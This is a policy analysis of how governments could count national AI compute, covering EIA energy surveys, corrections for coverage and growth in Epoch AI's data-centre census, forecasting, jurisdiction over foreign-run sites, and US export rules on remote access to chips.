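This register appears to be PJM's own rather than a national one, although a federal body approved it. It would therefore leave out Stargate Abilene in Texas and both Colossus sites in Memphis. It also lists loads of any kind, so it could include a steelworks of the right size.

Congress has taken a broader approach. On 1 December 2026 it approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*), which then went to President Trump (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*). The bill would mainly speed up permits for energy projects. But Edwards (2026) writes in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that it would also require utilities to report the electricity they sell to data centres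 separately from other sales. 商傳媒 adds that EIA would have to revise Form 861, on which utilities already report their sales and prices every year, to cover computing loads.

These figures would be a useful check on the operators' own returns, but they would miss electricity that sites generate themselves, and the owners of the largest planned campuses intend to generate a great deal. Utilities also have no reason to know which of their customers run AI. The Clean Cloud Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would collect data from data centres, cryptocurrency mines and the utilities that serve them, which seems better than relying on any one of these sources. The Congressional Research Service mentions buying data from private firms as another option, but that would bring back many of the estimates that a compulsory survey is meant to replace.

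### When companies don't answer

Voluntary surveys of data centres have drawn few usable responses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveyed 50 facilities in 2021 and got nine usable responses. The other 41 didn't reply, sent incomplete answers or didn't meet EIA's definition of a data centre. In Texas, under a third of companies answered a survey about data centres' water use.

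A low response rate distorts a capacity estimate more when sites vary greatly in size. Suppose a country has 45 data centres of 5 MW and five of 200 MW, for a total of 1,225 MW. If only nine of the small ones reply, the obvious correction is to multiply their combined 45 MW by 50 ÷ 9, which gives 250 MW, about a fifth of the true total. If officials instead get replies from only the five largest, they count 1,000 MW, or 82% of the total. When staff are limited, it makes sense to pursue the largest sites first.

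Sales data from utilities can show how much is missing:

Coverage of the survey = grid electricity reported by operators ÷ electricity that utilities sold to data centres

If Ardenia's data centre operators report buying 1.8 TWh and its utilities report selling 2.4 TWh to data centres, the survey covers 75% of the grid electricity that data centres use. Officials can then ask the utilities who bought the other 0.6 TWh. The comparison works only if operators and utilities use the same definition of a data centre and report on the same 12 months.

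Making a survey mandatory should raise the response rate, but it also gives companies a reason to sue. In early 2024, EIA began a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency mines under an emergency procedure that let it skip the usual public comment period. A trade association and a Bitcoin mining company sued, arguing among other things that there was no emergency and that EIA had underestimated how much work the survey would take to complete. A federal court in Texas temporarily blocked the survey the next day. Within about a week, EIA had agreed to end it and destroy the responses it had received.

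The two sides settled before the court ruled on whether EIA can compel answers, so the case doesn't show that EIA lacks that power. The senators' letter quotes a law that obliges anyone "engaged in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption" to provide the information EIA requires. By going through the full comment procedure this time, EIA avoids the main procedural complaint from 2024. A company could still challenge the new survey on other grounds, particularly if EIA adds questions that have little to do with energy.

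### Cost, trade secrets and security

The court's 2024 order noted three harms that the cryptocurrency companies alleged: penalties for not answering, the cost of answering and the disclosure of proprietary information. Data centre operators can raise the same objections, and can also argue that a list of their sites would help an attacker.

Cost is the weakest objection to EIA's current proposal. The agency estimates that all 1,400 returns will take 12,200 hours and cost $1,158,268, or under nine hours and about $830 each. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, even a 1 MW AI data centre costs around $38 million. EIA could be underestimating, as the cryptocurrency companies said it had in 2024, but even ten times the cost would be trivial. A landlord who had to collect equipment lists from dozens of tenants would have a stronger objection, which is another reason to let tenants file for themselves.

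The penalties are also small for companies of this size. At the time of the 2024 case, the maximum was $12,937 per violation. A small mining firm might worry about that, but a cloud company that wanted to keep its chip numbers secret could pay it. A law meant to reveal large AI clusters would need a penalty that grows with the size of the site or with each day of delay.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A rival that knew how many of the newest accelerators a company had, and where, could infer much about its plans and costs. Cloud companies have refused to give researchers these figures even informally. But SpaceX listed its chips by model and power in a securities filing, so the information isn't always too sensitive to publish.

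The usual answer to this objection is to publish only totals, as EIA plans to do under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. But a total can still reveal an individual company's data. Suppose Corvia's two data centres belong to different operators, and the government publishes the national figure of 187,500 H100e. Each operator can then subtract its own compute to find the other's. Statistical agencies normally withhold figures like this, so countries and regions with few operators may have no published total.

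The security risk of a register depends on what it records. The locations of most large data centres are already public, and anyone can find their cooling equipment and substations in satellite images, so a saboteur would learn little about them from an energy survey. A register listing every accelerator in the country by building and customer would be far more valuable to a foreign intelligence service. A government that keeps one has to protect it, and should probably leave out details it has no plan to use, such as the layout of the halls.

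Publishing everything, as the senators' letter recommends, would let outsiders find missing sites and correct errors, but would also give companies the strongest reason to resist. A sensible compromise for electricity might be to publish the power and location of large sites and keep details of their chips and customers confidential.

### Turning an energy survey into a count of compute

The operators of two 20 MW data centres could give identical answers to every energy question even if one centre held 22,200 H100e of B300s and the other held none. Some proposals would close part of this gap. *Information is Power* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, calls on Congress to have the EIA collect separate electricity figures for computing equipment, cooling, power delivery, AI training and AI inference. It notes that estimates of the energy used by one language model query range from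 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method.

Separating training from inference would help energy researchers, but it is a weak basis for compute governance. The same chips can do both, and their owner can switch them from one to the other without changing anything an inspector could see. The number of chips changes more slowly and is easier to verify. An energy survey would become far more useful to an AI regulator with a few extra fields:

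- the number of accelerators of each model, with those still in storage listed separately;
- the owner of the chips, the operator, and any customer that uses more than a set share of them;
- the date when each building or large block of chips came into use;
- where the chips went if the operator has sold or moved them since the last return.

The energy questions should stay, because they help catch false answers. Suppose the tenant with 12 MW in Ardenia declares 2,000 B300s and no other servers. At 2 kW per chip, plus 14% for other computing equipment, this hardware can draw at most 4.6 MW. If the landlord's meter shows the tenant's equipment using a steady 10 MW, at least 5.4 MW is unexplained. Neither the chip count nor the meter reading would look odd by itself, but together they would give an inspector good reason to visit.

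It might still be impossible to use the survey for regulation. The 2018 confidentiality law lets an agency use answers collected under it only for statistics, unless the respondent agrees. EIA could publish a national total in H100e, which would help a ministry plan public computing. But it couldn't pass a company's answers to an AI regulator, and the regulator couldn't use them to begin an investigation. EIA's authority is also limited to energy information. It could probably justify asking about chips, since they determine how much power a site needs, but questions about who rents them would be harder to justify.

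A government that wanted to enforce rules on AI developers would therefore probably need a separate register with its own legal basis. It could cover far fewer sites than the energy survey. With a threshold of 10,000 H100e, for example, it would apply to data centres with about 9 MW or more of B300s, and would leave out nearly all ordinary business computing. A threshold in H100e also wouldn't let more computing power go unreported as chips become more efficient, as a limit in megawatts would.

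## Measuring how fast a country is building

Two dated totals are enough to calculate a growth rate. If a country had 1,000 H100e in January and 1,500 in July, its compute grew by a factor of 1.5 in six months. The doubling time follows from that, with ln as the natural logarithm:

Doubling time = months between counts × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor)

If a country's recorded compute grows by 50% between two censuses six months apart, its doubling time is 6 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 = 6 × 0.693 ÷ 0.405 = 10.3 months. The calculation assumes that both census totals cover the same share of the country's compute. They rarely do, because census-takers keep finding data centres that were already running.

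### How a list grows without any building

Epoch AI's census shows how large this effect can be. It launched with 13 sites in November 2025. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported more than 60 in July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 86 for September, and Epoch AI listed 99 in late November. The last column of the table divides the tracked compute by the coverage. The September compute comes from Globaia (2026), which charts Epoch AI's figures.

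| Date | Sites | Tracked AI compute | Coverage | Implied world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 2.5 million H100e | 15% | 17 million H100e |
| End of March 2026 | – | 5.2 million H100e | 26% | 20 million H100e |
| July 2026 | over 60 | 12 million H100e | 27% | 44 million H100e |
| September 2026 | 86 | 13.9 million H100e | 44% | 32 million H100e |
| December 2026 | 99 | – | 46% | – |

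Even if nobody in the world had installed a chip between July and September, finding enough existing sites to raise coverage from 27% to 44% would have increased the tracked total by 63% (44 ÷ 27 = 1.63). The later rise in coverage from 44% to 46% would have added only about 5%.

The number of sites is an even worse guide to construction. Of the 96 sites listed on 18 November, 20 had nothing running, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figures for two sites already on the list, Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, by a combined 505 MW of IT power. These revisions added about as much power as five new 100 MW sites would, but did not change the number of sites.

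### Correcting for coverage

If the coverage is known on both dates, a simple correction removes the effect of discovery:

Real growth = tracked growth × old coverage ÷ new coverage

Between the end of March and early September, tracked compute rose from 5.2 to 13.9 million H100e, a factor of 2.68. Part of that rise came from better coverage. Multiplying by 26 ÷ 44 to correct for this gives 1.58, so the world's AI compute grew by about 58% in five months.

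Correcting for coverage doesn't give independent evidence of how much anyone built, because Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing the compute it tracks by the compute of all chips sold. The tracked totals therefore cancel out, leaving only the growth in the chip estimate, from 20 to 32 million H100e. The correction does show how much of the list's growth came from discovery.

The wide confidence intervals on coverage make the growth estimate still less certain. The December coverage figure of 46% has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Suppose the September figure of 44% is proportionally just as uncertain, and that tracked compute rose by 20% between the two dates. The central estimate of real growth is then a factor of 1.2 × 44 ÷ 46 = 1.15. If the errors in the two coverage figures are independent, the true factor could lie between about 0.6 and 2.3, so the world's compute might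 have shrunk by 40% or more than doubled. Both figures rely on the same kind of sales data, so much of the error is probably shared and would cancel, but how much is a guess.

A government also needs to know the coverage for its own country on both dates. For example, Epoch AI's June 2026 table has one Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya. The November list adds a second, DayOne Kempas, whose 422 MW nearly doubled Malaysia's tracked power, while worldwide coverage changed for mostly unrelated reasons.

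### The July total

The July row can't be right as it stands. It implies a world total of 44 million H100e, but the total two months later was 32 million. Applying the correction to July and September gives a growth factor of 0.71, which would mean the world lost more than a quarter of its AI compute in two months.

One possible explanation is that the 12 million included capacity that wasn't running yet. Liang gives the figure for sites that "have either entered operation or are under construction". The dated estimates and forecasts for each site in Epoch AI's June table add up to about 9.4 million H100e running at the end of July, 12 million in mid-November, and 29 million in spring 2028. (The table also has a test row that repeats Google's Omaha site and should be left out of any total.) The 12 million could therefore include several months of projected capacity, but it can't be the planned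 final size of all the sites.

Alternatively, all of the 12 million may have been operating and the 27% may have been out of date. Epoch AI had estimated 26% for the end of March. If the world total grew steadily between March and September, it was about 27 million H100e in mid-July, and 12 million would have been 44% of it, the same coverage announced in September. This explanation fits slightly better, but the published figures don't settle it. In either case, the July pair is not a sound starting point for a growth rate. The 63% is a fair illustration of how better coverage can be mistaken for growth, though the coverage may have risen over more than two months.

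### Following the same sites back

A better method is to take the sites on today's list and work out how much capacity each had on earlier dates. A newly discovered site then enters every total in the series, not just the latest one. Epoch AI can do this because satellite archives sell old images of sites it has just found.

Globaia's data do this for the 86 sites on the September list:

| | AI compute | IT power |
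|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 1.7 million H100e | 2.4 GW |
| September 2025 | 4.6 million H100e | 5.3 GW |
| September 2026 | 13.9 million H100e | 13.3 GW |

Compute at these sites tripled in the last year, doubling every 7.5 months. Power grew 2.5-fold, doubling about every nine months.

The next table compares the methods over two periods.

| | Tracked total | Corrected for coverage | Same 86 sites |
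|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to September 2026 | ×5.6 | ×1.9 | ×2.4 |
| April to September 2026 | ×2.7 | ×1.6 | ×1.5 |

The two adjusted figures agree closely for the shorter period. They differ more for the longer one, but both are less than half the raw increase.

A fixed set of sites can still give the wrong growth rate for a country. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's set opened in 2024 or later, so they started from zero, and the set leaves out older halls that have barely changed. Suppose Ardenia's old halls held 5,000 H100e in both years while its new sites went from 1,000 to 4,000. The new sites grew fourfold, but the country's total grew only 1.5-fold, from 6,000 to 9,000. A national census should therefore include old sites even if they barely change.

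Another error understates growth by making past capacity look larger than it was. Globaia explains that its chart draws a straight line between observations but uses the last verified reading for the current month. For Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre in northern China, the chart shows 82 MW on 1 September 2025, although Epoch AI counted nothing as running there until an image from 17 September. Totals based on the dates when capacity began operating avoid this error.

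The census-taker must also use the same version of the estimates for every date. In June, Epoch AI put Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e. By September, it put the site at 32,000, all from Nvidia H20s. Someone comparing the two versions would conclude that Alibaba had removed three quarters of the site's compute, when Epoch AI had only revised its estimate.

### Why the published doubling times differ

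Epoch AI publishes several measures of pace, and news reports sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single site by IT power, since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Largest single site by compute, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

The two records differ mainly because chips are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. A record site with 2.3 times the power and chips that do 1.4 times as much computation per watt would have 3.2 times the compute, close to the 3.3 observed.

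Chip sales measure how much capacity is added each quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that these additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total can grow at a different rate. If Ardenia has 9,000 H100e and adds 3,000 in one year and 7,500 in the next, its additions grow 2.5-fold, but its total grows from 12,000 to 19,500, a factor of 1.6. In a country with little old hardware, the total could grow faster than the additions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the worldwide total tripled in 2025, while new installations grew 2.7-fold.

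This also explains an apparent slowdown from doubling every seven months to every nine. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. The newer nine-month figure measures additions, and it starts after 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold. Growth has slowed since 2023, but comparing the two figures doesn't show by how much. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

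The seven-month doubling time for the compute record is also much less certain than it sounds, because it comes from only ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates in 1,000 simulations, annual growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times, or doubling every 5 to 10 months. The other two doubling times in the table fall within that range.

The size of the largest data centre is a poor guide to a country's total compute. Colossus 2 holds the current record with 1.475 million H100e, which is under 5% of the world's AI compute. Every record-holder since August 2024 has been in the United States, so the trend in records can't be used to track any other country. The record can also stay flat during rapid construction. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, even though the projected compute of the 86 sites triples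 over the year to September 2027.

### The United States, China and Malaysia

Each country's figures need three columns, because capacity that is running, being built or only announced grows at very different speeds.

| | Operating | Under construction | Only announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.4 GW at the five largest sites | 6.4 GW at the five sites with the largest plans, due in 2027 and 2028 | Hundreds of gigawatts of requests in Texas alone |
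| China | 339 MW at Horinger and Zhangbei | At Horinger, 46 MW due in December 2026 and 135 MW in February 2028 | Up to 50 buildings at Horinger, unconfirmed |
| Malaysia | 895 MW at two sites | Nothing more at those two sites | Several sites of hundreds of megawatts across Malaysia and other countries |

The first two columns give IT power and cover only known sites, so the table can't rank the three countries.

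Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the US sites with the largest planned capacity. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin is first at 2,263 MW, followed by New Carlisle, Stargate New Mexico, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana and Colossus 2. Together, the five should reach 9.1 GW by the end of 2028. They have about 2.7 GW now, nearly all of it at New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Fairwater.

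More than a quarter of the remaining 6.4 GW depends on the New Mexico site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million H100e there in the last quarter of 2028, but Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who followed the trouble over the site's gas pipeline, don't expect first power until 2029. If they are right, the American figure for 2028 falls to 4.7 GW.

A broader count gives a much larger total. Arnold (2026), in *AI data center build advances at full speed*, reports that the research firm BloombergNEF found over 23 GW of data centre capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three quarters of it (roughly 17 GW) in the United States. These figures include data centres unrelated to AI, and some of the sites counted will have opened since.

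The past growth of known sites is not a very useful measure of how fast China is building. Horinger and Zhangbei's combined power grew 2.7-fold in 14 months, from 127 MW in mid-September 2025 to 339 MW now. But the two sites have only 113,000 H100e, about 6% of the 1.8 million in China by ChinaTalk's chip count, and Epoch AI tracks them partly because they were expanding.

The official Chinese series covers far more than Epoch AI's list, but some of its apparent growth likewise comes from wider coverage. Between late December 2025 and the end of March 2026, the computing that the national platform could monitor rose by 60%, while its coverage of the official national total rose from 54% to 73%. Correcting for this leaves growth of 18%, which matches the rise in the national total. If that continued, China's AI compute would double in about a year. The same series had doubled in the previous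 six months, so it is too erratic to support a firm rate.

The unit matters more for China than for the other two. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts China's share of world compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips are less efficient. The choice of unit also affects growth rates, since Horinger's power is due to rise faster than its compute.

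Malaysia is easier to follow because it has few large sites. Nusajaya had about 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 280,000 in January 2026. In June, Epoch AI forecast that it would have 490,000 in October, and the site has since reached its full planned power. Kempas has too, so rapid growth at these two sites has ended for now.

AIAIAI.FYI's table lists current capacity as IT power and planned capacity as total facility power, so the difference between them does not measure future construction. The table lists Nusajaya at 473 MW now and 662 MW planned, and Kempas at 422 MW and 590 MW. At both sites the planned figure is 1.4 times the current one, which matches Epoch AI's usual peak PUE. The combined difference of 357 MW is mostly power for cooling that is already in place.

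The United Arab Emirates is in the opposite position. Its largest site, Stargate, had nothing running in June, when Epoch AI forecast that it would reach 250,000 H100e in December 2026 and 2 million in January 2028. Europe 2031 counts 5 GW of announced capacity in the Emirates, tied with India for the most on its list of gigawatt-scale projects outside the United States, China and Europe. A ranking by announced capacity would put the Emirates far above Malaysia, even though Malaysia had all of the two countries' running capacity in June.

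### Two to three years ahead

Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Large sites take between one and about 3.6 years to build, so this rule limits most of its projections to the next two or three years. A government that adopted the same rule in December 2026 could forecast most of the capacity opening in 2027 and some of the capacity opening in 2028. Most sites that will open in 2030 aren't under construction yet.

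Projected totals therefore flatten for a reason unrelated to how fast the industry is building. The compute of the 86 sites in Globaia's dataset is due to grow 3.1-fold in the year to September 2027, 1.4-fold in the following year, and by less than 0.1% during 2029. Globaia warns that the plateau shows where its data runs out and is not a forecast. A 2029 growth rate calculated from these totals would make it look as if construction had stopped.

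Even forecasts a few months ahead can be wrong. The next table compares Epoch AI's June forecasts for November with its estimates at the end of that month.

| Site | June forecast | Late November estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 H100e | 1,475,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,000,000 H100e | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Meta Prometheus | 1,000,000 H100e | 770,000 H100e |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 H100e | at most 769,000 H100e |
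| New Carlisle | 820,000 H100e | 818,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 H100e | 769,000 H100e |

The Cedar Rapids site, in Iowa, was due to open at that size on 15 November but wasn't among the five largest at the end of the month, so its capacity was no greater than that of the fifth-largest site. Some of the differences are probably revised estimates rather than changes of schedule. Individual sites missed their forecasts, at least one by a third or more, but the total was only 1% to 14% below the forecast because Colossus 2 grew faster than expected. Errors at individual sites also partly offset each other in a national projection, unless something delays many sites at once.

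Longer forecasts have had more time to go wrong. For example, in November 2025 Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, but it now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028.

A power shortage is the most obvious thing that could delay many sites at once. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the International Energy Agency counted 93 large "AI factories" with about 50 GW of projected capacity, and that grids are a tighter limit than chips. In PJM, the grid region that includes Northern Virginia and Ohio, the auction to secure supply for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement. A shortfall like that could delay electricity to finished buildings. Spare space elsewhere wouldn't help much, since Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant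 in the first half of 2026.

Vincent adds that local approvals have joined power and fibre connections as a constraint. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Opposition is more likely to stop new sites than ones already being built. Lordstown, Ohio, for example, has banned future data centres, but OpenAI's Stargate site there was already under way. If a census counts only sites that have been started, opposition mostly affects the later phases of those sites and the years beyond the census's horizon.

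Financing could slow construction too. The 14 largest listed data centre operators were on course to invest close to $750 billion in 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025, according to Arnold. In June, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations, forcing them to borrow or draw on savings. In a later case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A customer's withdrawal does not necessarily reduce capacity. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's exit from the Abilene expansion as a sign that plans can change after construction begins, but its June table still listed the expansion as opening in 2027, with Microsoft as owner and user.

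Chip supply limits how much all countries combined can build. Europe 2031 projects that growth in world AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. It also argues that a new data centre in Europe would mostly use chips that would otherwise have gone to one elsewhere. Projections for individual countries can each look reasonable but together require more chips than manufacturers will produce.

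The 86 sites are projected to hold 43 million H100e in September 2027, which can be roughly checked against the world total. If that total grows 2.5-fold from 32 million to about 79 million, the sites would need 55% of it, up from 44% a year earlier. This is possible, since new chips usually go to new buildings, but it leaves a smaller share for sites that aren't yet on the list. The projection also assumes chips that are hardly in use yet. Stargate New Mexico, for example, is projected to hold 5.1 million H100e on 1,750 MW, or about 2,900 H100e per megawatt, two and a half times the figure for Colossus 2. If those chips arrive late, the compute forecast would be far too high even if the buildings opened on schedule.

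## Using the total: jurisdiction, export controls and checks on agreements

To act on a national total, a government usually also has to know who runs the chips, who rents them and how wrong the total could be.

### Which governments can give orders

A state has authority over what happens on its own territory. Lawyers call this the territorial principle, and governments usually rely on it when they regulate data centres. It is also why the 2023 count of cloud regions sorted countries by the chips located in them. A government can send inspectors into a data centre, fine its operator or have its power cut off. To do so, it only needs a census to list each site's location and operator, and a good census provides most of this information for large sites.

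But under the nationality principle, a state can also claim authority over its own companies when they act abroad. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) describes two laws that work this way. The US CLOUD Act makes American providers disclose data they control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. Both laws are about information. They are precedents for regulating AI developers through the companies that host them, but neither by itself gives a state the power to stop a training run in another country.

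Countries' legal claims can overlap at a single site. Oracle runs a cluster for ByteDance in Johor, so Malaysia has authority over the building, the United States over Oracle, and China over ByteDance. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the governments. Malaysia could have the electricity cut off, while the United States could punish Oracle at home. If the two governments gave opposite orders, the location of the chips alone wouldn't determine which one Oracle obeyed.

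Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much compute outside the United States could fall under American law because of who operates it. In mid-2024 they used an AI search tool to look for "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies, in 193 countries. They then reviewed the sources by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. Chip numbers were public for few of the projects, so they used investment value as a proxy for compute.

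| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American firms ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects accounted for almost half of the investment, so counting buildings would badly understate the firms' role. The study's figure for the share of investment run by foreign companies, 53%, includes Chinese firms' data centres in China. Without those, the share is about 49%.

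Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing the US government could reach by either principle. They took a figure of 54% for the share of capacity inside the United States, and added 48% of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76%

The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centres of all kinds, so it's probably too low for AI. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the compute since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. If American firms run 56% of the remaining 18% and nothing in China, about 82% of the total is either in the United States or run by American firms. If they also run every AI project whose operator the study couldn't identify, that share rises to 87%. The unidentified operators make little difference to the world figure, but they matter a lot to a country that wants to know who runs its data centres.

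Other reasons for caution are that the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before most of today's largest sites opened, and include both planned and operating projects. A search for "sovereign" projects will probably also find more government-backed schemes than ordinary commercial ones. Richardson and colleagues call their result an initial estimate and warn that it could be too high because so little information about investment in China is public. American operators still seem to be ahead of Chinese ones, since they were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries, compared with eight for Chinese operators.

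### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments often build data centres at home so that they depend less on other countries. Hawkins and colleagues split this aim, known as compute sovereignty, into three levels:

- how much AI compute stands on the country's territory;
- the nationality of the companies that own the data centres;
- the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators.

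A country can have a lot of compute at one level and little or none at the next. Suppose Ardenia has 9,000 H100e, all of it in Nvidia chips. An American company owns the building that holds 6,000 of the H100e, and an Ardenian company owns the rest. Ardenia then has 9,000 H100e by territory, 3,000 by owner and none by supplier.

Few countries do well at the second level. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had cloud regions on their territory run by domestic companies. The census behind this finding covered nine large providers, so it missed smaller local firms. The third level is harder still. In the study of 775 projects, every AI project with information about its GPUs used American designs. China's own chips are an exception, but the study mostly missed them.

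Which level matters depends on what the government wants to do. To inspect a data centre, it needs the centre to be on its territory. Its ability to protect data from a foreign court depends on who owns the data centre, and its access to new chips depends on the supplier and the supplier's government. Hawkins and colleagues add that attracting data centres can make a country's supply of computing more secure, but also uses energy, water and land.

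The European Union and Malaysia have chosen almost opposite policies. According to Huynh, the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four tiers of sovereignty and effectively keep foreign providers away from sensitive work. For other work, it would mainly require them to keep data in Europe. Malaysia hosts both American and Chinese cloud companies so that neither government can cut it off completely, and accepts that both countries' laws may apply to data stored there. A census could help both the EU and Malaysia if it recorded the owner, operator and chip supplier of each site. The EU could see how much capacity would qualify for each tier, and Malaysia could see how much it would lose if one side withdrew.

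### Export controls and the chips China rents

Much of the public evidence on China's AI compute comes from private researchers. A bill introduced in August 2026, the China AI Power Report Act, would require the US secretaries of commerce and state to produce an official annual assessment for three years. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reports that the assessment would cover China's AI chips, chip factories, data centres and computing capacity, and attempts to evade export controls. The assessment would be public, with an optional secret annex. The annex could draw on intelligence that outside researchers don't have, but they couldn't check its findings.

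Even a perfect census of data centres in China would miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that these amount to about a million H100e, more than a third of all the compute the companies can use.

American export law long had the same gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore rent out chips to a customer in a country to which shipping them required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In guidance dated 31 May 2026, however, BIS (2026) told exporters that they needed a licence to supply the chips themselves to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in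 China, and that this requirement was older than the rules it had stopped enforcing in 2025.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes part of the gap. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out how it works:

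- A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), either at one data centre or across several that are linked to work as a whole.
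- A data centre that was already providing that much must get a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.
- Exporters also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent. In that case the exporter must report the transaction.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low, equal to about 760 H100s, which need only 1.1 MW of IT power. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 is about 760. To keep all their rented compute below the threshold, Chinese companies would have to spread it over some 1,350 unlinked data centres.

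A site census can't show who a data centre's customers are, so officials have to rely on operators to enforce the limit. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns or controls them indirectly.

The rule may not apply to the Johor cluster, because it exempts commercial recommenders, presumably systems that choose which videos or products to show people. ByteDance runs some of the best-known ones, so whether Oracle needs a licence may depend on what ByteDance uses the chips for.

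### What customer checks would add to a count

A government with customer records could publish a second total based on who uses the chips. Suppose a Corvian company rents 12,000 of the 34,000 H100e in Belmark. Belmark then has 34,000 H100e by territory and 22,000 by user, while Corvia has 187,500 by territory and 199,500 by user. The two countries' combined total is 221,500 either way, but adding Corvia's rented chips to the combined territorial total would count them twice.

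The November rule won't produce this second total by itself. It should give BIS information about large Chinese customers and about chips sent to American companies in the five named countries, but nothing obliges BIS to share that information with the host governments. Malaysia's government could know less than the American government about some of the chips in Malaysia. BIS's earlier *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from January, addresses users more directly. It makes know-your-customer checks and lists of remote users part of the process for exporting certain chips to China.

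The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access as well as hardware shipments. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress on 30 July. The Cloud Security Act, proposed in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Either bill will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed Congress when the new session begins in January 2027.

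Voluntary reports of suspicious customers might help investigators but would be nearly useless for a count, which has to include every large customer. The Remote Access Security Act looks more promising because it would fix a weakness in the November rule. That rule controls hardware, so its main threat to a data centre that already has its chips is that it may not get any more. The threat is weak unless the company wants to expand.

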